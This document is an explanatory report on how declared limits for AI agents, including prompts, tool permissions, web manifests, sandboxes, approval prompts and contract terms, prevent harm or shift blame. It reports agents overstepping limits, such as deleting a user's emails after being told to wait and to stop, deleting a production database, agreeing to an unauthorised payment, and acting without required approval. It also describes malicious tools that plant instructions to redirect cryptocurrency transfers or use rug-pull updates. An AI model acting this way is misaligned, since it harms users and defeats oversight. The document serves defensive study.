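# Declared limits on AI agents: when they reduce harm and when they only shift blame

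## What a declared boundary is and what it is supposed to do

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or sending a message, as well as producing text. Companies that build or use agents increasingly state in advance what an agent may do, what it may not do, and what it may do only with a person's approval. Such a statement is called a declaration, or declared boundary. It is usually meant to prevent overreach, which is any action beyond what the agent's user or operator asked for or permitted. It also leaves a written record that a company can use after an accident to argue that someone else was at fault.

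### How an agent acts

Researchers and regulators have not settled on one definition of an agent, but their descriptions overlap. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components: a model, a set of tools, and instructions. A tool is a function that the model can call, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model either calls a tool or replies in text at each step. The surrounding software adds the tool's result to what the model reads next, so it influences the next step. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which the agent reads a written description of each tool.

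An agent's tools largely determine how much damage it can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how freely it chooses among them). An agent with read-only access to a database cannot corrupt it, even if its model reasons badly.

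### The refund agent

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to handle customer service chats. The retailer declares three limits: the agent may refund up to $200 per transaction, may not delete customer records, and must ask an employee before emailing anyone outside the company. The firm that built the agent is the developer, the retailer is the deployer, and the customer who types a request is the user.

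These limits resemble ones that companies already set. OpenAI advises developers to bring in a person when an agent is about to cancel an order, authorize a large refund or make a payment, at least until they have some confidence in the agent. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. In one IMDA case study, the business-software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT ticket by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer to approve it. It does not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it is better evidence of what a declared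 boundary looks like than of what effect it has.

No list of limits can be complete. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare the problem with the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A person told to send a document overnight for up to $100 may choose the courier, because the instruction leaves that open, but owes the extra $50 if they spend $150 without authority. A software agent has no money and faces no penalty, so the developer, the deployer, the user or the seller has to bear the $50. What the parties wrote down beforehand will matter a good deal when they argue over who should pay.

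### Four kinds of declaration

The retailer can write its $200 limit in several places, and the choice affects both what the limit does and whom it addresses.

Instructing the model is the easiest option. The retailer adds a sentence about the limit to the system prompt, which is text the deployer places before the customer's message and the customer normally does not see. Developers train models to give this text priority over what the user types, but an instruction works only if the model follows it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of the software company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

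Permission settings limit what the agent's tools can do. The retailer can configure the refund tool to reject any amount above $200, give the agent no means of deleting records, and hold outgoing email until an employee releases it. This is enforcement, because a mechanism outside the model stops the forbidden action whatever the model outputs. IMDA prefers it to prompting where possible. But a setting can look stricter than it is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, describes HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. Although Breeze requires approval for actions by default, agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

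Published safety documents are written for customers, regulators and the public. They include company-wide safety frameworks, pages listing an agent's known limitations, and system cards, which are a developer's reports on how it tested a system. Staufer and colleagues found references to a safety framework for 15 of the 30 agents and no framework for 10. Only four agents had a system card of their own, as opposed to one for the underlying model, and the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues consider this a weak form of "safety-washing", in which the principles are public and the evidence is selective. Their survey relies on public information, so a company with good unpublished controls would score badly. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for judging how mature an agent is, has separate entries for "limits documented" and "least privilege", which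 means that the agent has only the access its current task requires. A team can therefore pass the first while failing the second.

Contract terms are addressed to people who might later sue. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a boundary for the customer rather than the software by forbidding customers to use the agent's actions to gain unauthorized access to a system. The same terms make customers responsible for all actions the service takes on their behalf and limit Anthropic's total liability, as far as the law allows, to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, read 14 such documents from nine providers of coding tools and found that they consistently tend to place responsibility for correctness, safety and legal compliance on users. The study does not cover how courts would apply these contracts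 to an agent that acted alone.

The four kinds need not agree. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) documents a mismatch at Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, but Cursor also sells a feature that evaluates them against criteria the user set once and records the result as an approval. In the retailer's case, the prompt might contain a $200 limit while the refund tool accepts refunds of up to $5,000 and the website terms hold customers responsible for any errors. All three texts would be declarations, but none would stop a $3,000 refund.

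### Some legal and organizational terms

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured party normally has to prove that the other side owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the loss by doing so. A retailer that knew its agent was overpaying refunds but left the refund tool uncapped could face such a claim from anyone it owed that duty.

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm regardless of how careful it was, though the injured party must still connect the harm to the defendant's product or activity. Proof that the retailer drafted sensible limits therefore does not by itself defeat the claim, and the limits help mainly by preventing the accident.

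A safe harbor is a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan and following it. An affirmative defense is one that the defendant must prove, for example that it had followed a recognized security standard. If the defendant succeeds, the injured party can still lose after proving every part of the claim. Legislators sometimes write a safe harbor as an affirmative defense. "Liability shield" is a broader term for any legal or contractual effect of a declaration that reduces what its author pays for harm.

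How much blame a declared limit can shift depends on who is holding the business responsible. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, holds a business responsible for an agent just as for an employee, even if another firm built the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A British retailer therefore could not defend itself to the regulator by pointing to its supplier's documentation, though it might still recover money from the supplier under their contract.

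The distinction between symbolic and substantive adoption comes from the study of organizations. An organization adopts a safeguard symbolically when it has the safeguard in form only, and substantively when it builds the safeguard into how people work. For example, a retailer has adopted the rule about outside email only symbolically if it puts the rule in a policy manual but leaves the mail tool unrestricted. To adopt the rule substantively, the retailer could hold each message in a queue and give someone the time to read it. Compliance theater is visible, symbolic activity that satisfies a reviewer or a court but does little to reduce harm.

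### Two hypotheses

One view is that declared limits mainly reduce harm. Writing a limit down forces a company to decide what the agent is for, gives engineers something to build and testers something to check, and warns users what not to expect. The rival view is that declared limits mainly shift blame. On that view, the company writes the limit for a future dispute and uses it after an accident to show that the agent, the user or the supplier went outside it.

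| | Mainly reduces harm | Mainly shifts blame |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rates | Overreach becomes rarer or less costly than with similar agents that have no declaration | Little change, or a rise if people supervise the agent less |
| Who pays afterwards | Much the same parties as before, for a smaller total | The declaration's author pays a smaller share; users, customers or other firms pay more |
| Spending on real controls | Rises with the declaration, because somebody must build the caps and approval steps | Stays flat or falls, while spending on drafting and documentation rises |

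A harm rate can hide rare but catastrophic failures. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety by multiplying the probability that it breaks a constraint by the average severity of the breaches, then subtracting the result from 1. Each breach has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a limit in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.99. They keep this number out of their overall reliability score because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. For the retailer, a declaration that prevented hundreds of $10 overpayments but failed to prevent one deletion of the whole customer database would look excellent in a count of incidents.

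A company's own losses are an even poorer guide. Suppose the refund agent overreaches 100 times a year, each incident costs $500, and the retailer bears the full $50,000. If better controls halve the number of incidents, the retailer's losses and the total harm both fall to $25,000. If the number of incidents stays the same but new contract terms move half of each loss onto customers, the retailer's losses also fall to $25,000, but the total harm is still $50,000. Anyone testing the hypotheses therefore has to measure the losses of customers and outsiders as well, and those are harder to find.

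Both hypotheses can be true of one declaration, because it can reduce harm and also reduce the company's share of the harm that remains. In the same example, if incidents fell by half and customers bore half of each loss, the retailer would pay $12,500. Riedl and Desai describe two platforms that did something close to this. eBay spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, with 70 staff assigned to counterfeit goods, although no law required the program, and it then won a lawsuit brought by the jeweler Tiffany. YouTube built a system to detect videos that infringe copyright, and the plaintiff in a major suit limited its claims to material posted before the system began. Both controls were expensive and in actual use, and they also reduced what the companies owed. Riedl and Desai give no figures for the counterfeits or infringing videos stopped, so the cases are better evidence of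 the legal benefit than of reduced harm.

Whether the two effects occur together depends partly on the conditions attached to protection. Treude reports that OpenAI's service terms offer some business customers indemnification (a promise to cover certain legal claims) but exclude those who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. That exclusion shifts risk to customers but also gives them a reason to leave the features on. Courts could attach similar conditions. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that was told only to arrange networking at Davos but agreed to a five-figure sponsorship payment. The paper argues that the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the system allowed this without spending caps, limits on the agent's authority or confirmation steps. Under that approach, a company would need real controls before it could shift the blame.

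The law on liability for AI agents is far from settled. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in it, especially for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies accountable for what their systems do. Where the law leaves a gap, contracts and published limits have more influence over who pays.

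A single declaration can also be substantive in one clause and symbolic in another. The retailer could build the $200 cap into the refund tool, state the ban on deleting records only in the prompt, and cite both in court. The cap would prevent oversized refunds, but the ban would do little to protect the records, even though it might still help the retailer's defense.

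## How a written limit becomes a limit on what the agent can do

A limit on an agent can be a sentence, a file that other software reads, a check in the code around the agent, or a restriction in the operating system. The stronger forms depend less on what the model outputs, but they can be less precise. An operating system can stop a refund tool from opening a file, but it cannot distinguish a $200 refund from a $2,000 one.

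| Layer | Who writes it | Who verifies it | What happens when the agent tries to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language instruction | User or deployer | Usually nobody | The action goes ahead unless the model follows the instruction |
| Tool description or annotation | The tool's author | Nobody by default | The tool runs whatever its code contains |
| Manifest | Website owner or tool author | Whoever reviews the file, if anyone does | The agent's software blocks the action if its developer built in the check |
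| Rule checked at each call | The deployer's engineers | The same engineers, by testing | The software rejects the call and returns an error |
| Operating-system sandbox | The tool's author lists needs; the user grants them | The user, when granting access | The file does not open or the connection fails |

### Instructions in plain language

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant she ran on a Mac mini, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, she told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway and continued after she twice ordered it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes by hand. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to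 her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails, though the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them.

Yue said the instruction to wait was lost during context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches that length, the surrounding software replaces the history with a shorter summary. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue had first tested the agent on a small "toy" list of emails and called the move to a full inbox a "rookie mistake". The user thus took the blame for the failure of a limit that existed only as text. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at an industry conference and criticized "accountability laundering", her term for companies answering that "the algorithm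 did it".

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation as an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a mailbox, tools to list, read and delete emails, and an instruction like Yue's. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the software summarized it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to carry on, but did not authorize any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary but deleted emails after it in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction straight after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so a model can also break a rule it has just read.

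The agent in that test ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, and newer models may delete less often. But summarizing loses instructions more generally. The summarizers Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of such rules on average, because their prompts emphasize the task's goals, current state and next steps. In one set of agent sessions, labeling a rule as important raised the best open summarizer's rate from 24% to 38%. When a separate small model copied each of the user's rules into a list and the software attached that list to the summary, the summary kept more than 90% of them. This largely solves the problem of lost rules, but the list is still text, and the agent's model may not follow it.

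Agents also break limits written in a deployer's system prompt. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* reports that in 20% to 78% of tasks, agents broke rules that code could have enforced, even though their system prompts contained the full policy. The highest figure came from a medical-records agent whose simulated users were trying to manipulate it. On airline tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the rate from 52% to 20%. Current models may well do better again, but a lower rate does not rule out the violation a company most wants to prevent.

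### Tool descriptions

A tool's description is a declaration by the tool's author. The model normally cannot see the underlying code, and MCP has no built-in check that the description matches it. Some descriptions also carry an annotation, a short label in a fixed form. For example, some tool descriptions in one in-car assistant begin with REQUIRES_CONFIRMATION. Software can act on a label more easily than on a sentence, but the label's accuracy still depends on its author.

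*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often tool descriptions are wrong. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents. One such tool submits orders to the MAX exchange. Its description says that a confirmation prompt requires the user's explicit approval, but the code submits the order without any prompt.

Their definition compares a tool's functions (Φ) and its effects on its surroundings (Ψ), such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if

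`(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)`

A tool's description doesn't match the tool if the claimed functions differ from the actual ones, or if running the tool has an effect that the description does not disclose. Claiming a function that does not exist therefore counts as a mismatch, but warning of an effect that never occurs does not. A supplier could pass the second test by listing every imaginable side effect, which would tell its customers very little.

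DCIChecker checks whether each tool's description matches its code. It first finds the tools in the server's source code, extracts their descriptions, collects the code behind each tool by following function calls up to three levels deep, and picks out sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then compares each description with the code twice, answering one prompt about whether they are consistent and another about whether they are inconsistent, because the wording of a question can bias the answer. If the answers differ, the model is given a third prompt to review the reasons for each and decide. On 400 real tools that the researchers labeled by hand, the first prompt alone caught only 47% of the mismatches. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false.

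The survey covered 19,200 description-code pairs from 2,214 servers, and the checker flagged 1,907 pairs, or 9.93%, as inconsistent. But 2,170 of the tools had no description, so the rate among tools with descriptions is 11.2%. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool. The most common type of inconsistency, at 35% of cases, was a description claiming functions that the code lacks. Undisclosed side effects made up about a quarter. For instance, one tool was described as converting local PDF files, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

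The 400 hand-labeled tools also show how often the checker errs. Half were tools it had flagged and half were tools it had cleared. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent and five of the cleared ones were not, which gives a precision of 96% (the share of flags that were right) and a recall of 97% (the share of real mismatches that the checker caught). That recall is too high for the whole survey, where cleared tools outnumbered flagged ones by about eight to one. If 2.5% of all 15,123 cleared tools had a mismatch, as in the sample, the checker missed nearly 400, its recall was closer to 83%, and about 13% of the tools with descriptions were inconsistent. An estimate based on five misses is uncertain, but it suggests that the published rate of inconsistency is too low.

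The checker does not distinguish carelessness from deceit, and Shi and colleagues do not estimate how much of the mismatch is deliberate. Some of their evidence points to carelessness. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common type of mismatch, which may come from shared templates and documentation habits. Other cases are almost certainly deliberate. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Google Maps tool whose code builds a hidden network address from a list of character codes and sends requests there instead of to Google. The missing confirmation prompt is harder to classify, because an unfinished feature and a trap could produce the same code. Either way, the user's order goes through without approval, and the tool's author can still point to a description that promised an approval step.

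### Manifests for websites

A manifest is a file in a fixed format, so ordinary software can apply the limits in it without a language model interpreting them. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for websites, called agent-permissions.json. The site's owner publishes the file at a standard address, where an agent's software can find it. It is inspired by robots.txt, which site owners have used since 1994 to list pages that search engines should skip.

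The proposal separates rules on page elements from rules on higher-level actions. A rule on a page element allows or forbids an interaction, such as clicking or submitting a form, sometimes with conditions. It identifies the element with the same selectors that web designers use for styling. A site might allow at most ten clicks an hour on its "Post" button, or require a person's confirmation before the agent follows a link. The browser software that carries out the agent's clicks can check each one against the file and block any that break a rule, whatever the model outputs.

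Rules on actions cover behavior that isn't tied to a single button, such as impersonating an administrator or sending direct messages to other users. Site owners write these rules in plain language after a term such as MUST NOT, and the agent's software adds them to the model's prompt. They have the same weakness as any other instruction, and a malicious site could also use them to insert its own instructions.

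Even the rules on page elements bind only agents whose developers choose to apply them. Marro and colleagues deliberately left enforcement out of the standard, partly because many small sites could not afford the infrastructure. They expect makers of agent software to turn the checks on by default, and sites to concentrate on blocking agents that ignore the file. Experience with robots.txt only partly supports this expectation. The major search engines have consistently followed it, but bulk scrapers often ignore it. Marro and colleagues built working software for both agents and sites, but did not measure how many agents comply.

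### Rules checked at each call

A deployer controls the code between the model and its tools, so the deployer can add a rule there that runs on every call. Before an airline agent cancels a ticket, for example, the code can compare the customer's identity with the name on the ticket and reject the call if they differ. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* calls such rules symbolic guardrails and contrasts them with neural guardrails, which use a second model to judge what the first one is doing.

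To find out how many requirements such rules can cover, the researchers reviewed the policies of three test environments: an airline's customer service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and simple measures were enough for 88 of those. For most of the 88, the code only had to validate the details of a call. For the rest, it restricted the format, asked the user to confirm, or displayed a fixed reply. The other five enforceable requirements needed rules about the order of calls or a way to track where information flows.

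The 74% applies to policies that were already precise. The same researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 49 stated no requirements and another 19 stated only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". A company that declares such broad limits gives its engineers much less to enforce. The share also varied by agent, from 17 of 18 requirements for the in-car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical one, whose policy a language model had written.

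Code that rejects every forbidden call necessarily reduces violations of those rules to zero. It did not make the agent less useful, since task completion rose in every comparison. Completion rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5 on airline tasks, although the second increase could easily be chance. A likely reason is that the agent receives an error message stating which requirement the rejected call broke, and can then try a permitted way of finishing the task.

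### Sandboxes

Checking a tool call does not help if the tool's code does something else once the call goes through. To contain a faulty or malicious tool, the operating system has to enforce the limit. Many MCP servers run with all the privileges of the agent that started them, so a weather tool may be able to read private keys stored on the same computer. AgentBound, built by Bühler and colleagues, restricts such a tool without changing its code.

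In AgentBound, a tool ships with a manifest that lists general capabilities, such as reading files, connecting to the network, or reading environment variables (settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys). The capabilities come from a fixed vocabulary modeled on Android's app permissions. When the agent runs the tool, the user turns each capability into a concrete permission, such as read-only access to one folder or connections to one web address. AgentBound then starts the tool in a container, an isolated compartment that by default has no access to the rest of the computer. It attaches the approved folder, copies in the approved variables, and sets a firewall to allow connections only to the approved addresses. If the agent requests a permission outside the manifest, AgentBound aborts the run.

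Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers for review. The reported accuracy of 80.9% rests on about 17 acceptances and four rejections, because 74% of the developers did not answer. In a more informative test, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the automatic versions matched exactly in 28 cases. In 23 of the 29 individual differences, the automatic version had left out a capability. Such an omission may break a feature, but it does not expose anything. In the other six, the automatic version gave a tool more access than it needed.

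The team also tested 14 malicious servers from two public collections. The sandbox stopped eight completely and part of a ninth, which combined several attacks. For example, it blocked the Google Maps tool because the hidden address was not on the approved list. The attacks that succeeded needed no forbidden access to the computer. In one, the description of a tool for telling the time contained an instruction to the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The time tool did nothing forbidden, and the wallet tool made a transfer, as it was designed to do.

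Enforcing the limits slowed the tools only slightly. Starting a tool took up to about 400 milliseconds longer, and each later operation took less than one extra millisecond. But the protection depends on the container software being secure, since an attacker who broke out of the container would also escape the limits.

### When a tool changes after approval

A supplier can update a tool after a company has approved it, which can make the company's declaration misleading even though nobody has edited it. Suppose the refund agent's payment tool can only look up orders and issue refunds in March, and the supplier adds store credit in June. The retailer's check applies the $200 cap only to refunds, so nothing limits the credit, although the retailer's published statement about refunds is still literally true.

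Shi and colleagues include this kind of drift among the innocent causes of mismatch. The malicious version is a rug pull, in which a tool behaves well until people trust it and then changes. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a weather tool whose description changes after the third call to instruct the agent to read a configuration file and retrieve secret keys. A review at the time of approval would miss both drift and a rug pull because neither would have happened yet.

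A sandbox that blocks everything not on its list offers some protection, because an update that needs a new kind of access fails until somebody grants it. AgentBound stopped the rug pull in its attack tests. Such a sandbox would not stop the store credit, which could use the same connection to the payment service as refunds. Because the manifest ships with the tool, an update can also bring a longer manifest, and the protection then depends on whether the user notices the new permission request. Updates can also break web manifests. A rule that identifies a button by its name in the page's code stops working when a designer changes that name.

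### Which of the refund agent's limits software can enforce

Software can check all three of the retailer's limits exactly if the retailer first decides what they mean. In the $200 cap, "per transaction" doesn't specify whether the agent may refund $150 twice on the same order. Checking the order's running total of refunds would prevent this. To ban deletions, the retailer has to restrict editing as well as remove the delete function, because replacing a customer's name and address with blanks also destroys the record. For email, the code can identify recipients outside the company by comparing their addresses with the company's domain.

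Other limits depend on what a conversation means. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found four kinds of requirement that code could not enforce as written: a particular tone, a ban on invented information, a set procedure for the conversation, and rules that call for common sense. One rule of the last kind forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so somebody has to decide what counts as asking. The retailer could instead block the compensation tool until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule perfectly, but it would also block the tool when a customer wrote "I'd like something for the delay".

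The exact limits also apply to the agent's tools, not its words. An agent that cannot refund more than $200 can still tell a customer that $500 is on its way, unless the software supplies the wording of refund messages. The cap also cannot determine whether a customer deserves a particular $180 refund, so the retailer has to leave that decision to the model, with or without a second model checking it, or to an employee.

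## Limits that leave the last decision to a person

The retailer's rule about outside email works differently from its refund cap. The software reliably holds each message, but an employee decides whether to send it. If an approved message turns out to contain another customer's address, the retailer has a record of who approved it.

Products differ in when they ask for approval and how the person can respond. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks the person to approve a plan, while OpenAI's Codex can run freely inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would reach outside it. Some systems let the person edit an action before approving it, and others only let the person approve or reject it.

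The person also needs to understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

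### An experiment with user-written rules

One possible remedy is to let people set rules in advance, so they face fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading bank transactions, and reading private messages.

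Yan compared three permission designs:

- **Per-action approval:** participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **User-written rules:** participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

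| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the total time they saved compared with per-action approval could easily be due to chance.

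Most of the rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in all. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, bringing the total number of overreach actions that went ahead to 148.

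Private information is the clearest example. Every action in that category was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no useful work. Participants could not have known this, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed, compared with 12 of 34 under per-action approval.

Yan did not collect participants' reasons. The high approval rate may partly reflect who received the prompts, since the people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and avoid the question. But that cannot explain why 60% of all overreach went through under user-written rules and only 40% under per-action approval, because those figures include the actions that rules blocked. People who have written rules may assume that the rules have screened out anything serious. Participants reported a high sense of control in all three designs, including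 the one that blocked the least.

Overreach is not always harmful. All 31 rule-writers who received a prompt about phoning the airport approved it, and some might have been glad of the call. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still 61% under user-written rules and 32% under per-action approval, so the phone call does not explain the difference between them.

The experiment also covered only a single simulated day, and participants risked no money or data of their own. Yan assigned every action to its category by hand, but a real product would need software to do this. In a separate test, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Because the experiment compared whole designs, it cannot separate the effect of writing rules from that of the broad categories or the timing of decisions. Yan also added participants to the rules group after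 random assignment had ended. In the original sample, the gap between the rules group and the per-action approval group was even larger, at 25 points, but that sample included only 16 rule-writers.

The results suggest that a company should not count an "ask" rule as a prohibition, even if the user wrote it. Standing rules can still be useful, since a "never" rule blocked every action it covered.

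### What commercial agents offer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems for user permissions and tried out five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They checked whether each proposal required little work from the user, specified rules precisely, and enforced them without relying on an AI model's judgment. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

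The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval so often that users were likely to stop paying attention, or to let a model decide while giving users little explanation or control. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Agent mode opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

An agent may act without asking even when the user has set it to require approval. Claude offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each tool. With "Needs approval" selected, it once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. Claude said the user's request implied permission. A draft is fairly harmless, but the user had no setting that guaranteed a prompt and kept the tool available. Michael and Roesner tested the products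 in May and June 2026, so the details may have changed, and they could not see the products' internal code.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier account that put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests may be safe. To judge how well users review requests, researchers need to know how often users approve requests they should have rejected.

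In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid professional testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, stopped 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had rejected.

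Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Still, the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since it was the same throughout.

Professional users describe similar habits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true figures may be worse.

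Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30% to 37% and requests for changes fell from 11% to 6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. The agents' code may have improved over the seven months studied, which would justify some of the change, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

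### Who takes the blame for an approved action

Companies' terms often assume much more careful supervision than these studies found. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for its agents' actions and the content the agents share on their behalf. Users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. They are also responsible for purchases, and must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

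Under Anthropic's consumer terms effective October 2025, users are not to rely on an agent's actions without independently confirming their accuracy. The terms also cap Anthropic's liability to users and require users to cover Anthropic's losses from claims arising from their use of those actions. A user who approved a harmful command after 50 harmless ones would not have met the confirmation requirement, and neither would most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

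Under such terms, the user can be responsible without having approved anything. *Acting with AI* reports that in the Davos case, Sebastian Heyneman was asleep when an agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He told the organizers that he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. An approval prompt might have prevented the deal. But if Heyneman had clicked "approve" without reading the prompt, it would have been much harder for him to argue that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

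The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its maker. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Elish argues that blaming the pilots obscured how automation had shaped the situation they faced.

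The concept applies when people receive more blame than their control over the outcome justifies. An employee has real control when there is one email to check, the recipient is visible and there is time to read it, and can fairly be held responsible for an obvious mistake. The same employee has much less control when approving hundreds of messages in an hour. The approval record could look identical in both cases, so anyone assigning blame also needs to know how many requests the employee handled and what each one showed.

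### The older case of driver assistance

Carmakers faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed. They declare an operational design domain for an automated driving system, which is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as certain types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The manufacturer can enforce this limit by making the system unavailable in other conditions, or can describe it in the manual and rely on the driver to respect it.

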